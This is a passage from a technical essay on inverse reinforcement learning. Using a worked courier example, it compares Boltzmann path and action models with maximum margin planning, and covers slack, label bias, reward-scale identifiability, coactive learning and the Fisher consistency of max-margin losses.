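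At the optimum, the model's expected counts equal the demonstrator's, so a robot that samples its paths from the model does no better on average than the demonstrator. In the courier example, this robot takes B one day in five, while a robot that takes the best path under the learned weights chooses A every day.

The derivation above assumes that actions have certain outcomes. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues approximate a path's weight by multiplying exp(R_w(y)) by the probability of the random events along the path. This can favor gambles. Suppose one road earns 1 for certain and another earns 0 or 2 with equal chance. The first has weight e, about 2.72, and the second has ½(1 + e²), about 4.19. The model then gives the gamble a probability of 61%, although the average rewards are equal. Gleave and Toyer trace this to the entropy of the random events, which the objective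 includes along with the entropy of the choices. Maximum causal entropy, a later version by Ziebart and others, includes only the entropy of the choices and would make the two roads equally likely.

### Three routes and label bias

The action model and the path model agree in the courier example because the courier makes only one choice. Ziebart and colleagues use a small road network to show how the two models can differ. Three routes from a start to a destination earn the same reward. Route 3 separates from the others at the first junction, while Routes 1 and 2 share a road before splitting later.

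Under the path model, routes with equal rewards have equal probabilities, so each route gets one third. Under the action model, the driver faces two equally good actions at the first junction and takes each with probability 50%. One leads to route 3, which gets 50%. The other leads along the shared road to a second junction, where the driver again chooses evenly, so routes 1 and 2 get 25% each. On the return trip, the driver reaches the junctions in a different order, so the probabilities change.

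Researchers who work on sequence models call this label bias. The action model divides probability only among the alternatives at each junction. Q* for the shared road depends on the best continuation, regardless of how many other good ones there are, so the routes through a part of the network with many branches have to share a fixed amount of probability.

Label bias can even make the best route less likely than the worst. In the table, the three routes have slightly different rewards, and β = 1.

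| Route | Reward | Action model | Path model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 32.7% | 39.8% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 29.6% | 36.0% |
| 3 | 0 | 37.8% | 24.2% |

Under the action model, 62% of drivers take the shared road, because its best continuation is 0.5 better than route 3. But these drivers then split between two routes, each of which gets less than the 38% on route 3. Raising β to 5 removes the problem in this example, because about 57% of drivers then take route 1.

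The two models can therefore learn different rewards from the same trips. Suppose a driver uses the three routes equally often. With β = 1, the path model learns equal rewards for all three. The action model learns rewards for routes 1 and 2 that are higher than route 3's by ln 2, or about 0.69, because the driver takes the shared road on two thirds of the trips, twice as often as route 3.

The difference comes from the value assigned to the future, and a model of separate actions can avoid it. Suppose the driver values the second junction at ln(e⁰ + e⁰) = 0.69, which counts both continuations, whereas Q* counts only the better one. The driver is then twice as likely to take the shared road as route 3, and each route has a probability of one third. Kang calls the general form of this calculation the soft Bellman equation. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route and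 activity choice, also explains that local choices based on these soft values produce an exponential distribution over whole paths.

Drivers may not behave like the path model. If routes 1 and 2 differ only in the last hundred metres, most people would probably regard them as one route, and 50/25/25 is then the more sensible prediction. *LESS is More* (2020) makes this objection with four equally good trajectories, one passing to the left and three to the right. The path model puts only 25% on going left, because there are more ways to go right. Transport researchers have long known about this problem. According to *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020), plain logit over overlapping paths gives unrealistic probabilities, and a common remedy adds a correction to each path's reward based on how much it overlaps with others.

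The path model has a clearer advantage in computation, because its log-likelihood has no local maxima below the global one when actions have deterministic outcomes. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the action model can have several, since the optimal policy that defines Q* changes with w. They also report that the path model predicted taxi routes somewhat better.

### Only the product βw

The courier's 80 days on A gave w = 1.39 at β = 1 and w = 0.69 at β = 2. In both cases βw = ln 4, so they fit the record equally well. The same ambiguity arises for any single demonstrator when nothing constrains the size of the rewards.

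In the path model, multiplying β by any positive number k and dividing w by k doesn't change any path's probability. The exponent for path y goes from βw·f(y) to (kβ)(w/k)·f(y), which is the same number, and every term in the partition function also stays the same.

The action model needs one more step because Q* depends on the optimal policy. Dividing w by k divides the value of every policy by k, so the optimal policy stays the same and Q* is also divided by k. Multiplying this new Q* by kβ gives the original βQ*. In both models, every possible record therefore has the same likelihood under (β, w) and (kβ, w/k), so we can learn the product βw from demonstrations, but collecting more of them can't tell us the rationality β and the reward weights w separately.

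*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) describes the same ambiguity in competitive games. A highly rational player with little at stake behaves just like an erratic player with a lot at stake. Similarly, a courier who takes road B one day in five may be careless, with B much worse than the other road, or careful, with B only slightly worse. The probability of an error depends on β times its regret, so we can infer only that product from the courier's record, not the regret itself.

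Researchers set the scale by convention. Bierlaire notes that logit models commonly set β to 1 and estimate the weights, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the same default in models of human preference judgements. Others fix the size of the reward and estimate β. Ratia and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, and Virk and colleagues require ‖w‖ to equal a known constant. If the courier's w has size 1, the record gives w = 1 and β = 1.39. This β is only as meaningful as the assumed size. In a simulation, Virk and colleagues assumed sizes from a tenth of the true size to ten times it. The error in the direction of the reward weights stayed low throughout, but according to their analysis, the estimated noise level is wrong by the same factor as the assumed size.

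Choosing a road depends only on the reward's direction, so a wrong β does no harm here by itself. It can do harm when a prior or another constraint fixes the reward's scale. To measure β, an observer needs choices whose rewards are already known. Comparing the β of several demonstrators who share one reward is easier, because the same unknown scale applies to all of them.

Even with β fixed, many reward functions can produce the same Boltzmann policy, because adding the same amount to the value of every action in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, when β is known, this policy determines only how far each action's value falls short of the best in its state.

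### A prior on β

A Bayesian observer can treat β as another unknown. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf give β a gamma prior, which allows any positive value, and infer the reward and the demonstrator's policy together. They consider the 2007 likelihood an "ad hoc" choice and the weakest point of that approach. Their own framework starts with a prior on how policies relate to rewards, which could be based on the Boltzmann rule or on a prior over how far the demonstrator's policy falls short of optimal. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also puts a prior on β and averages over β to get the likelihood of each reward.

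A prior on β can represent the observer's uncertainty about it, but it cannot make the record informative about the scale of w. Suppose the observer thinks β = 1 and β = 2 are equally likely and has a flat prior on w over a wide range. After the courier's hundred days, w is close to 1.39 if β = 1 and close to 0.69 if β = 2. The posterior probabilities of these cases are about two thirds and one third. This ratio comes entirely from the priors. At β = 2, the weights that fit the record span half as wide a range, so they hold half as much of the flat prior. The posterior mean of w is about 1.16, and even ten thousand days of demonstrations from this courier would not change the ratio or the mean. A is the better road in both cases.

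## Can slack express how suboptimal a demonstration is?

Slack can express degrees of suboptimality. Under any given reward weights, a demonstration's slack and its negative log-probability under the path model with β = 1 each exceed its regret by a limited amount. Unlike the negative log-probability, slack depends on only one competing behaviour and does not correspond to a probability of making the mistake.

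### Slack and log-probability both follow regret

Slack has the same formula as regret, except that it adds the task loss to the reward of each alternative before taking the maximum. Task loss is never negative, so adding it cannot lower the maximum, and slack is at least as large as regret. If L_max is the largest task loss of any alternative, adding task loss raises the maximum by at most L_max. Therefore

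regret ≤ ζ_i ≤ regret + L_max.

A similar argument works for the path model. With N possible paths, the negative log-probability of a demonstration is

−ln P(y_i) = ln Σ_y exp(βR_w(y)) − βR_w(y_i).

The sum includes the best path, so it is at least as large as that path's term. None of its N terms is larger, so it is at most N times that term. Taking logarithms gives

β·regret ≤ −ln P(y_i) ≤ β·regret + ln N.

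The table shows both penalties for a choice between two options, with a margin of 1 and β = 1. In the first row the options are equally good, and in every other row the demonstrator chose the worse one.

| Regret | Slack | −ln P | Probability of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.31 | 27% |
| 3 | 4 | 3.05 | 4.7% |
| 10 | 11 | 10.00 | 0.005% |

Raising the regret from 3 to 10 adds 7 to the slack and 6.95 to the negative log-probability. For bad mistakes, the two penalties grow at almost the same rate, so both reflect how bad the mistake is. They differ more when the demonstration is good. If the demonstrated option is better than its rival by 3, its slack is zero and stays there as the lead grows, while its negative log-probability is 0.05 and keeps falling towards zero.

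This close agreement holds only for linear slack. With squared slack, the penalties in the table become 1, 4, 16 and 121, so a single very bad demonstration counts for far more than in a Boltzmann model.

On a real map, both bounds can be loose. If some route shares none of a demonstration's 15 segments, L_max can be 15, and a slack of 10 could then mean any regret from 0 to 10. With a million possible paths, ln N is about 13.8, so even an optimal path can have a low probability. To calculate the regret under the learned weights, one can run the planner without the added task loss and subtract the demonstration's reward from the reward of the path it finds.

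The harder problem is that the weights are estimates. In the courier's record of 80% A and 20% B, the learned w is 0.2 when the regularisation strength λ is 3, 0.6 when λ is 1, and 1 when λ is 0.5. A day on B then has a slack of 1.2, 1.6 or 2 respectively, although the courier made the same mistake each time. Slack can rank demonstrations under one set of learned weights, but its size doesn't measure how much true reward the courier lost. The Boltzmann model has the same problem, because the record determines only the product βw. To measure the loss, an observer needs information from outside the record, such as a known reward or a declared limit on the demonstrator's regret.

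### The low-temperature limit

Slack is also what remains of a certain Boltzmann-style penalty when the noise disappears. Add the task loss to the reward in the path model's formula, and divide the logarithm by β:

S_β = (1/β) ln Σ_y exp(β[R_w(y) + L(y_i, y)]) − R_w(y_i).

The sum again lies between its largest term and N times its largest term, so

ζ_i ≤ S_β ≤ ζ_i + (ln N)/β.

As β grows, the last term shrinks to zero and S_β tends to ζ_i. For example, at w = 0.6 a day on A has a slack of 0.4, and the softened version S_β is 0.91 at β = 1, 0.43 at β = 5 and 0.402 at β = 10.

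This connection comes from structured prediction. *A Primal-Dual Message-Passing Algorithm for Approximated Large Scale Structured Prediction* (Hazan and Urtasun) uses it to join conditional random fields, which give each possible labelling of an object a Boltzmann probability, with structured support vector machines, which use the hinge loss. The paper combines them in one objective with a temperature ε, which is 1/β here. Setting ε = 1 gives the paper's version of the conditional random field, and ε = 0 gives the structured support vector machine. *Blending Learning and Inference in Structured Prediction* (Hazan, Schwing and colleagues, 2012) describes how one update rule turns into the other. As the temperature falls, the average that a Boltzmann model subtracts in its update concentrates on the labelling with the highest total of reward and task loss. At zero, the update becomes the subgradient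 step that maximum margin planning uses.

The task loss is essential to this limit because without it the same calculation gives the plain regret, which is zero for every demonstration when w = 0. Sollich (2002), in *Bayesian Methods for Support Vector Machines*, found the same problem in two-class classification. As the noise in an ordinary logistic model goes to zero, its most probable solution tends to zero everywhere. Sollich offers this as another way to see why support vector machines need a margin.

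With the task loss, however, the formula no longer describes how the demonstrator chooses. The added term favours options that differ from the demonstrated one, so the distribution depends on what the demonstrator chose. At w = 0 and β = 1, it gives A 27% if the courier took A, and B 27% if the courier took B. These can't both be choice probabilities from a single model, because the courier must take one of the two roads and the probabilities would have to sum to 100%.

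Gimpel and Smith (2010), in *Softmax-Margin CRFs*, studied the case β = 1 and showed how it relates to an ordinary likelihood. The softened penalty equals

−ln P(y_i) + ln E[exp(L(y_i, y))],

where E is the average over options drawn from the ordinary Boltzmann model. The second term is at least as large as the expected task loss, so it penalises weights that give a high probability to options very different from the demonstration. For the courier's 80/20 record, without regularisation, this extra term raises the learned w from 1.39 to about 2.15. An ordinary Boltzmann courier with that weight would take A on 90% of days, which is more often than the real one did.

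The extra term can still make predictions more accurate. Gimpel and Smith trained programs to find names of people, places and organisations in news text. On the test data, their combined objective scored 85.84 on F1, a measure of accuracy out of 100, against 85.46 for plain likelihood and 85.28 for the max-margin objective. Both differences were statistically significant. The labels were meant to be correct, though, so we can infer little from this result about demonstrators who make mistakes.

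Weights learned near the slack end of the scale may predict poorly if someone later uses them in a noisier Boltzmann model. In a small experiment, Hazan and Urtasun trained models to restore 10 × 10 black-and-white images after flipping each pixel with probability 0.2. A model trained at a temperature of 0.01 made 2 errors when predicting at that temperature and 10 when predicting at a temperature of 1.

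### One rival or all of them

A slack variable measures only the demonstration's largest shortfall against any alternative. Suppose a courier can choose among 100 roads and takes one that earns 0, and let the task loss be 1 for every other road. In one city, one of the other roads earns 1 and the remaining 98 earn −5. In another city, all 99 other roads earn 1. The regret is 1 and the slack is 2 in both cities, although the courier took the second-best road in the first city and the worst road in the second.

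The path model gives these cases very different penalties. At β = 1, the chosen road has a probability of 23% in the first city, where it is the second-best option, and 0.4% in the second, where it is the worst. The penalties are 1.48 and 5.60. The Boltzmann penalty therefore depends on how easily the courier could have done better, as well as how much better the best road was.

This extra information helps if the 99 roads are real alternatives, because a courier who misses all of them has made a more surprising mistake. If they are small variations on one route, the path model overcounts them, as it does with overlapping routes, whereas adding near-copies of the strongest competitor doesn't change slack.

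An observer who wants to predict a demonstrator's behavior needs probabilities for the possible paths. Ziebart and colleagues describe maximum margin planning as incapable of density estimation, meaning that it cannot give the probability of a demonstrated path. When they compared methods on taxi routes, they reported an average log-probability of −6.85 for the path model and −7.91 for the action model, but had to leave the entry for maximum margin planning empty.

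### Why exponentiated slack is not a likelihood

One could try to fill this gap by treating slack as a negative log-probability. If exp(−ζ) were the probability of a day's choice, minimising total slack would be the same as maximising the likelihood of the record.

The courier example shows why this fails. A day on A has a slack of max(0, 1 − w), and a day on B has max(0, 1 + w). At w = 0, exp(−ζ) is 0.37 for each road, for a total of 0.74. At w = 1, it is 1 for A and 0.14 for B, for a total of 1.14, whereas probabilities would add up to 1 at every w.

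Dividing by one fixed constant cannot repair this, because the total changes with w. Dividing by the total at each w does produce probabilities, but it changes the answer. For w between −1 and 1, the result is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2w)),

which is the Boltzmann model with β = 2. Its likelihood for the 80/20 record peaks at w = 0.69, whereas the total slack without regularisation is lowest at w = 1. Minimising slack therefore favours a larger weight partly because the unnormalised values add up to more there, and so it is not maximum likelihood.

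### Bayesian readings of margin methods

Sollich had ignored normalisation in an earlier version of the model and replaced it for that reason. The new version is a proper probability model that keeps the usual support vector machine solution. It first multiplies exp(−ζ) by a constant so that the total over the two classes never exceeds 1. If we treat the two roads as classes, with a penalty of 1 per unit of slack, the total becomes 0.65 at w = 0 and 1 at w = 1.

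Sollich's version accounts for the missing 0.35 with a restart rule. A computer draws a weight from a prior and generates the data one point at a time. If a draw falls in the missing probability, the computer discards the whole data set and starts again with a new weight. A weight of 0 has a 1.3% chance of generating ten days of data without a restart, while a weight of 1 never causes one. This makes up for the unequal totals, and the most probable weight is exactly the one that the support vector machine finds.

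The construction is mathematically sound, but it is a strange account of a demonstrator. The effective prior on w depends on how many days the observer will record, because small weights are less likely to survive a longer record. The construction also does not describe why a courier takes the wrong road. Sollich instead aimed to give users of support vector machines a principled way to set the slack penalty and estimate class probabilities.

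In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim showed that several existing inverse reinforcement learning methods find the most probable reward under a suitable prior and likelihood. Maximum margin planning without its task loss is one of these methods. With linear slack, its prior is Gaussian and its likelihood is proportional to exp(−β × regret), where regret is the optimal value minus the average value of the demonstrations.

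This likelihood is very close to the path model, in which an option with regret r is exp(−βr) times as likely as the best one. Dividing exp(−βr) by its sum over all options gives the Boltzmann probabilities. The two methods therefore differ only in the partition function, which margin methods leave out.

Leaving out both the normalising constant and the task loss makes the trivial reward w = 0 the most probable one, since a Gaussian prior centred on zero also favours it. Restoring the task loss prevents this, but the exponent is then −βζ instead of −β × regret, and the sum over possible demonstrations still depends on w. Choi and Kim's result shows that margin methods and Bayesian methods both balance a measure of fit against a preference among rewards. Since one can exponentiate almost any penalty in this way, the result does not show that maximum margin planning contains a model of human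 error.

Choi and Kim also argue that a single most probable reward can be better than the posterior mean that Ramachandran and Amir recommended. In their example, five states form a chain, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right. The expert always tries to move right. The posterior mean averages over many rewards that do not fit this behaviour, and its optimal policy stays in the leftmost state once there. The optimal policy for the most probable reward is the expert's. This is a reason to accept a point estimate when the aim is to reproduce an expert's behaviour.

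### Coactive learning

In coactive learning, slack does measure the quality of what a person provides. A program proposes an option, and the user responds with one that is usually somewhat better but not necessarily the best. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) introduced the method for systems such as search engines, where a user's clicks can suggest a better order for the results.

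Let y_t be the proposal in round t, ȳ_t the user's correction and y_t* the best option. Let w* be the user's true reward weights, which the program does not know. In the later version of the theory, by Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015), in *Coactive Learning*, the slack ξ_t satisfies

R_w*(ȳ_t) − R_w*(y_t) = α[R_w*(y_t*) − R_w*(y_t)] − ξ_t.

The left side is the improvement the user made. The bracket on the right is the largest improvement available, and α, which is between 0 and 1, is the fraction of it that serves as the standard for good feedback. The slack is how far the user falls short of that standard.

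Suppose a navigation program proposes a route that earns 4 when the best route earns 10, and let α be 0.5. The standard then requires an improvement of 3. A correction to a route that earns 7 has a slack of 0, and a correction to one that earns 5 has a slack of 2. If the user instead picks a route that earns 3, which is worse than the program's proposal, the slack is 4. If the user finds a route that earns 9, the slack is −2. The 2012 version used an inequality and did not allow negative slack. Negative slack lets unusually good corrections offset poor ones.

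The program learns by a simple rule. It proposes the option with the highest reward under its current weights, then adds the difference in features between the correction and the proposal:

w ← w + f(ȳ_t) − f(y_t).

If no feature vector is longer than F and the weights start at zero, the program's average regret over T rounds satisfies

average regret ≤ (1/(αT)) Σ_t ξ_t + 2F‖w*‖ / (α√T).

Regret here means how much reward the program's proposals lose compared with the best options, under the user's true weights.

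The proof relies on the program always proposing the option that scores highest under its current weights. Each correction therefore scores no higher than the proposal under those weights, which limits the length of the weight vector to at most 2F√T after T rounds. The inner product of the learned weights and w* equals the sum of the true improvements from the user's corrections. Since an inner product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, this sum is at most 2F√T‖w*‖. Replacing each improvement with its expression in terms of α and ξ_t gives the bound.

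As T grows, the second term of the bound goes to zero, but the first remains if the user keeps falling short. With α = 0.5 and an average slack of 0.2, the bound allows a long-run average regret of 0.4. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove a version for noisy users, in which a correction has to meet the standard only on average over the user's possible choices. Random mistakes then don't raise the long-run bound if good corrections balance them. Systematically poor corrections add slack in every round, and more rounds do not remove it.

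Maximum margin planning calculates its slack, ζ_i, under the weights it is learning and tries to make it small. In coactive learning, the slack ξ_t depends on the true reward, so the program cannot calculate or minimise it. Shivaswamy and Joachims use α and the slack only to analyse the algorithm, which needs neither to run. The size of the slack also depends on the chosen α. In the navigation example, lowering α to one sixth removes the slack from the route that earns 5, but it triples both terms of the bound for any given amount of slack.

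To check whether people give useful corrections, the researchers used records of 16 students who searched Google for the answers to ten questions. For each question, they moved the results a student had clicked to the top of the original ranking, and five people judged how relevant the results were. The new ranking was better in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%. This supports the assumption that clicks usually improve a ranking, but the researchers could test it only because they had relevance judgements that the learning program would not see.

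Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) applied the method to two robots in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, with a total of 35 household tasks and 16 grocery checkout tasks. A user could choose a better movement from a ranked list, or correct one point on the proposed path by moving the robot's arm or using a screen. For instance, a person could move a knife away from a flower without demonstrating the best possible movement of the whole arm. Jain and colleagues use the noisy version of the theory, with slack to account for bias in the feedback, and their regret bound has the same two terms.

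They compared this method with an online version of maximum margin planning that treated every correction as an optimal demonstration, testing how well each method ranked 3,400 movements that experts had rated. The margin method did much worse in both settings, even though the researchers had chosen its regularisation strength in hindsight to give it an advantage. They attribute its poor performance to the contradictory and suboptimal examples it accumulated. The comparison is somewhat unfair to maximum margin planning, because its designers did not intend it for partial corrections. Still, slack did not make up for a constraint that required each correction to beat every other movement, when the user had indicated only that it was better than the robot's proposal.

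## What does each method learn when demonstrations contradict one another?

When a courier sometimes takes road A and sometimes road B, slack and Boltzmann models both assign a higher reward to the more common road. But with light regularisation, linear slack learns the same reward whether the majority is narrow or wide. With three or more roads, slack may assign them all equal reward, however much data the observer has.

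### From frequencies to weights

Suppose the observer's record is so long that chance no longer matters, and the courier takes A on a fraction p of the days. As before, w is the reward of A minus the reward of B, a day on A has slack max(0, 1 − w) and a day on B has slack max(0, 1 + w). For w between −1 and 1, the objective with linear slack is

p(1 − w) + (1 − p)(1 + w) + (λ/2)w² = 1 − (2p − 1)w + (λ/2)w².

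Its slope is zero at w = (2p − 1)/λ. Above w = 1, the days on A have no slack left to lose, while the days on B keep gaining slack, so the objective rises. For p above one half, the learned weight is therefore

w = min(1, (2p − 1)/λ).

With λ = 0.1, the weight reaches 1 at p = 0.55 and stays at 1 for larger p. The method therefore learns the same reward from a courier who takes A on 60% of days as from one who takes A on 90% of days.

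With squared slack and no regularisation, the objective is p(1 − w)² + (1 − p)(1 + w)², which is lowest at a weight of w = 2p − 1. The Boltzmann likelihood is highest when the model's probability of A equals p, which at β = 1 means w = ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Share of days on A | Linear slack, λ = 0.1 | Linear slack, λ = 1 | Squared slack, λ = 0 | Boltzmann, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
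| 55% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 4.60 |

Slack discards the degree of agreement only when it is linear and lightly regularised, as in the first column of weights. Squared slack preserves it, and a regularisation strength of λ = 0.1 would shrink its weights by only about 5%. Linear slack also preserves it as long as regularisation keeps w below the margin. With λ = 1, linear slack gives exactly the same weights as squared slack.

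In *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities*, Bartlett and Tewari (2007) proved the general version of this for support vector machines with two classes, where λ shrinks towards zero as the data grow. Linear slack then gives w = 1 for every p between one half and one, so an observer cannot recover p from w on any interval. With squared slack, the observer can recover p over the whole range, and for the courier p = (1 + w)/2. They also analysed blends of the two. If the penalty is one third squared slack and two thirds linear slack, the observer can recover p only between 25% and 75%. For the courier, w = 4p − 2 in that range, so 60% agreement gives 0.4, while 75% and 90% both give 1.

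Linear slack has the compensating advantage that fewer training examples affect the solution. At p = 0.9, the days on B pull w down with a total strength of 0.1, so the days on A need only 0.1 of their available 0.9 of upward pull to hold w at the margin. Bartlett and Tewari report that the share of examples that matter under linear slack tends to twice the lowest possible error rate, which here is twice 10%, or 20%. Under squared slack, every example from a noisy situation matters. Support vector machines that store their training examples make predictions faster when fewer of them matter. A planner that stores only reward weights gains no speed this way, so the advantage is a weak reason to prefer linear slack for learning rewards.

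Ratliff and colleagues used squared slack in their path-planning experiments. The objection that slack is insensitive to how often each option was demonstrated therefore doesn't apply to the version of maximum margin planning they tested, at least when there are only two options.

### When the frequency matters

A robot that only has to choose between A and B does not need to know how often the demonstrator chose A. Every method in the table gives A the higher reward whenever p is above one half, so a planner that maximises the learned reward will take A every day. Linear slack may even be the steadier choice. Under the Boltzmann model, a courier who takes A on 99% of days has w = 4.60, and one who takes A on 99.9% has w = 6.91. Nine recording errors in a thousand days would be enough to produce that difference.

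The frequency starts to matter when the robot has to trade one consideration against another. Suppose the courier takes a free road over an otherwise identical toll road 60% of the time and a flat road over a hilly one 90% of the time, and faces the two choices equally often. The reward has one weight for a toll and one for a hill. Linear slack with λ = 0.1 gives both a weight of −1, so the learned reward is the same whether the robot takes a toll road or a hilly one. The Boltzmann weights are −0.41 for a toll and −2.20 for a hill, so the robot takes the toll road, and the model predicts that the courier would do the same 86% of the time. Squared slack gives −0.2 and −0.8 and also favours the toll road.

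Squared slack and Boltzmann models can still rank routes differently, because they convert choice frequencies into weights on different scales. If the courier avoids tolls 80% of the time and hills 99% of the time, squared slack gives weights of −0.6 and −0.98, so two tolls are worse than one hill. The Boltzmann weights are −1.39 and −4.60, which make one hill much worse than two tolls.

The Boltzmann answer is right only if the courier makes mistakes less often when more is at stake. Suppose the courier dislikes tolls and hills equally but avoids tolls less reliably because a tree often hides the toll sign. With the same frequencies of 80% and 99%, a Boltzmann model would estimate that a hill is more than three times as bad as a toll. Linear slack would give the two equal weights, which is correct here, but only because it ignores the frequencies. The Boltzmann model assumes that frequency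 reflects strength of preference, and the frequencies alone can't confirm that.

### A third road and no majority

Suppose the courier can also take a third road, C, and takes A on 40% of days and B and C on 30% each. Each road has its own weight, so w_A is the reward of A, and the task loss between any two different roads is 1. A day on A then has slack max(0, 1 + max(w_B, w_C) − w_A), and the formulas for B and C have the same form.

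If the three rewards are equal, every day has a slack of 1. Suppose the observer raises the reward of A by g, which is at most 1. The slack falls by g on the days on A, but it rises by g on all the other days, because A is now the strongest competitor to both B and C. With linear slack the average becomes

0.4(1 − g) + 0.6(1 + g) = 1 + 0.2g.

Any lead for A makes the objective worse, although A is the most common road.

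The same holds for any other choice of rewards. Suppose one road's reward exceeds the next highest by g, and the courier takes that road on a share p of the days. The slack is at least 1 − g on those days and at least 1 + g on the rest, so the average is at least 1 + (1 − 2p)g. This is above 1 whenever p is below one half and g is positive. If two roads tie for the highest reward, the slack is 1 on days when the courier takes either of them and higher on days when the courier takes the third. Equal rewards are therefore the only solution, up to a constant added to all three. Regularisation doesn't change this, since it also favours equal rewards.

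Squaring the slack does not give A a lead either. If A leads by g, the average squared slack is 1 + 0.4g + g², which is again lowest at g = 0. The Boltzmann model gives A a lead of ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29, over each of the other two roads and reproduces all three frequencies.

Even when one road has a majority, slack does not rank the other two. Suppose the courier takes A on 60% of days, B on 30% and C on 10%. The constraint for a day on A compares A only with whichever of B and C has the higher reward. Raising the lower reward until the two tie therefore adds no slack on days on A, and it reduces the slack on days on the lower-reward road. Without regularisation, linear slack places both B and C 1 below A, and squared slack places both 0.2 below. Squared slack therefore reflects how often the courier takes A, but not how the remaining days divide between B and C. The Boltzmann model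 places B 0.69 below A and C 1.79 below. If roadworks close A, the Boltzmann model favours B, while either form of slack leaves B and C tied.

Doğan, Glasmachers and Igel (2016), in *A Unified View on Multi-class Support Vector Classification*, tested the no-majority case with these frequencies. They placed 500 training points on a circle divided into three sectors. Each point had a 40% chance of receiving its correct label and a 30% chance of receiving each of the other two. A support vector machine that used only the largest shortfall, as maximum margin planning does, set all its weights to zero and guessed at random at all five regularisation strengths tested, which spanned a factor of 10,000. A machine that added up the shortfalls against every alternative predicted well when the regularisation was strong enough.

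Ordinary data sets rarely cause such a severe failure. Doğan and colleagues compared nine machines on twelve standard benchmarks, and most of the accuracies were close together. In further tests with linear models, the machine that uses the largest shortfall was one of the two best. It fell behind on the Abalone data, where the task is to predict the age of shellfish. With a nonlinear model, it got 21.3% of test cases right, against 27.5% for the machine that adds up the shortfalls. No machine did better, so many shellfish probably have no majority class. In most classification problems the correct label is much less ambiguous, so the largest shortfall is a reasonable guide.

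### When the failure disappears

A penalty is Fisher consistent if minimising its average over the whole population always leads to the prediction with the lowest expected task loss. When every mistake has the same task loss, that prediction is the most common option. Liu (2007), in *Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support Vector Machines*, reviewed several ways of extending support vector machines beyond two classes. Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2021), in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses*, credit this work with the result that, when every mistake has the same task loss, the hinge loss that uses the largest shortfall is consistent only if some option has a probability of at least one half. This condition matters for the courier's three roads. It always holds with two options, which is why the first two roads caused no trouble.

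*On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods* (Tewari and Bartlett, 2007) showed that changing the shape of the penalty cannot remove this condition. No penalty that applies a convex function to the largest shortfall, including squared slack and smooth functions, is consistent for three or more classes. Adding up the squared shortfalls against all the alternatives is consistent, but adding up the unsquared shortfalls is not always enough. The unsquared sum gives A the highest reward when the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%, but it gives A and B equal rewards when the shares are 45%, 35% and 20%.

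Regularisation can partly make up for an inconsistent penalty. Doğan and colleagues proved that, with a sufficiently flexible model and very strong regularisation, penalising the sum of unsquared shortfalls finds the most common option, in effect by a vote among nearby training points. They also proved that no regularisation strength, even one that changes with the amount of data, achieves this when the penalty is the largest shortfall. Equal rewards minimise both the slack and the penalty on the weights, so changing the balance between them makes no difference.

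A sum over all alternatives is practical for three roads but not for the routes across a city. Maximum margin planning needs only the single strongest competitor, which an ordinary planner can find. The results for structured prediction, where the options are complicated objects such as paths, are therefore more relevant to it. Nowak-Vila and colleagues proved three results about the largest shortfall when the task loss can vary between pairs of options:

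- It is consistent whenever some option has a probability of at least one half and the task loss is a distance, meaning that it is the same in both directions and a detour through a third option never makes it smaller.
- It is consistent for all frequencies if the task loss is a distance along a tree, which is a network with only one way to get between any two points.
- With more than two options, it can be consistent for all frequencies only if the task loss is a distance and every three options have some option, possibly one of the three, that lies on a shortest route between each pair.

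Three roads A, B and C with a task loss of 1 between each pair fail the last condition. If B were between A and C, the task loss between A and C would have to be 2. Three equally long routes that share no segments fail it for the same reason if they are the only options.

If the roads lie side by side, with B in the middle, the observer could instead set the task loss between A and C to 2 and leave the other two losses at 1. These losses are distances along a tree, so slack now gives a consistent answer, which is B, even though the courier takes B on only 30% of days. Planning B has an expected task loss of 0.7, against 0.9 for A and 1.1 for C, because B is always at most 1 away from the road the courier took. Average slack is 1.4 if B's reward leads the others by 1, and 1.7 if all the rewards are equal. A Boltzmann model with a separate weight for each road still puts A first. An observer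 who wants to stay close to the courier's route on average may prefer B, since consistency guarantees a low task loss. It does not guarantee a correct reward, and if the courier is a Boltzmann chooser, A has the highest true reward.

Other repairs to slack keep a single penalty per demonstration. Liu proposed truncating the hinge loss, so that one bad demonstration can add only a limited amount. If the limit is 1, a lead of 1 for A reduces the average penalty on the three equally distant roads from 1 to 0.6. However, the objective is no longer convex and can have misleading local minima. Nowak-Vila and colleagues instead restrict the search for the strongest competitor. Ordinary slack searches all mixtures of options, while their version considers only those for which the demonstrated option would be the best prediction. With shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, equal rewards then have an average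 penalty of 0.67, and a lead of 1 for A reduces it to 0.6. A further version, max-min-margin, is consistent for every task loss, but its penalty is harder to compute. Nowak-Vila and colleagues leave open whether a program can efficiently search the restricted set of mixtures when there are very many options.

All these theorems assume that the learned reward can give each option in each situation its own value. A reward that is a weighted sum of a few features usually can't, and this limits Boltzmann models too. Suppose the three roads differ only in length, at 1, 2 and 3 miles, and the courier takes them on 30%, 40% and 30% of days. The path model matches only the average feature counts, and a weight of zero already gives the right average of 2 miles. The model therefore learns that all three roads are equally good, although the courier takes the middle one most often.

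### Majorities on long routes

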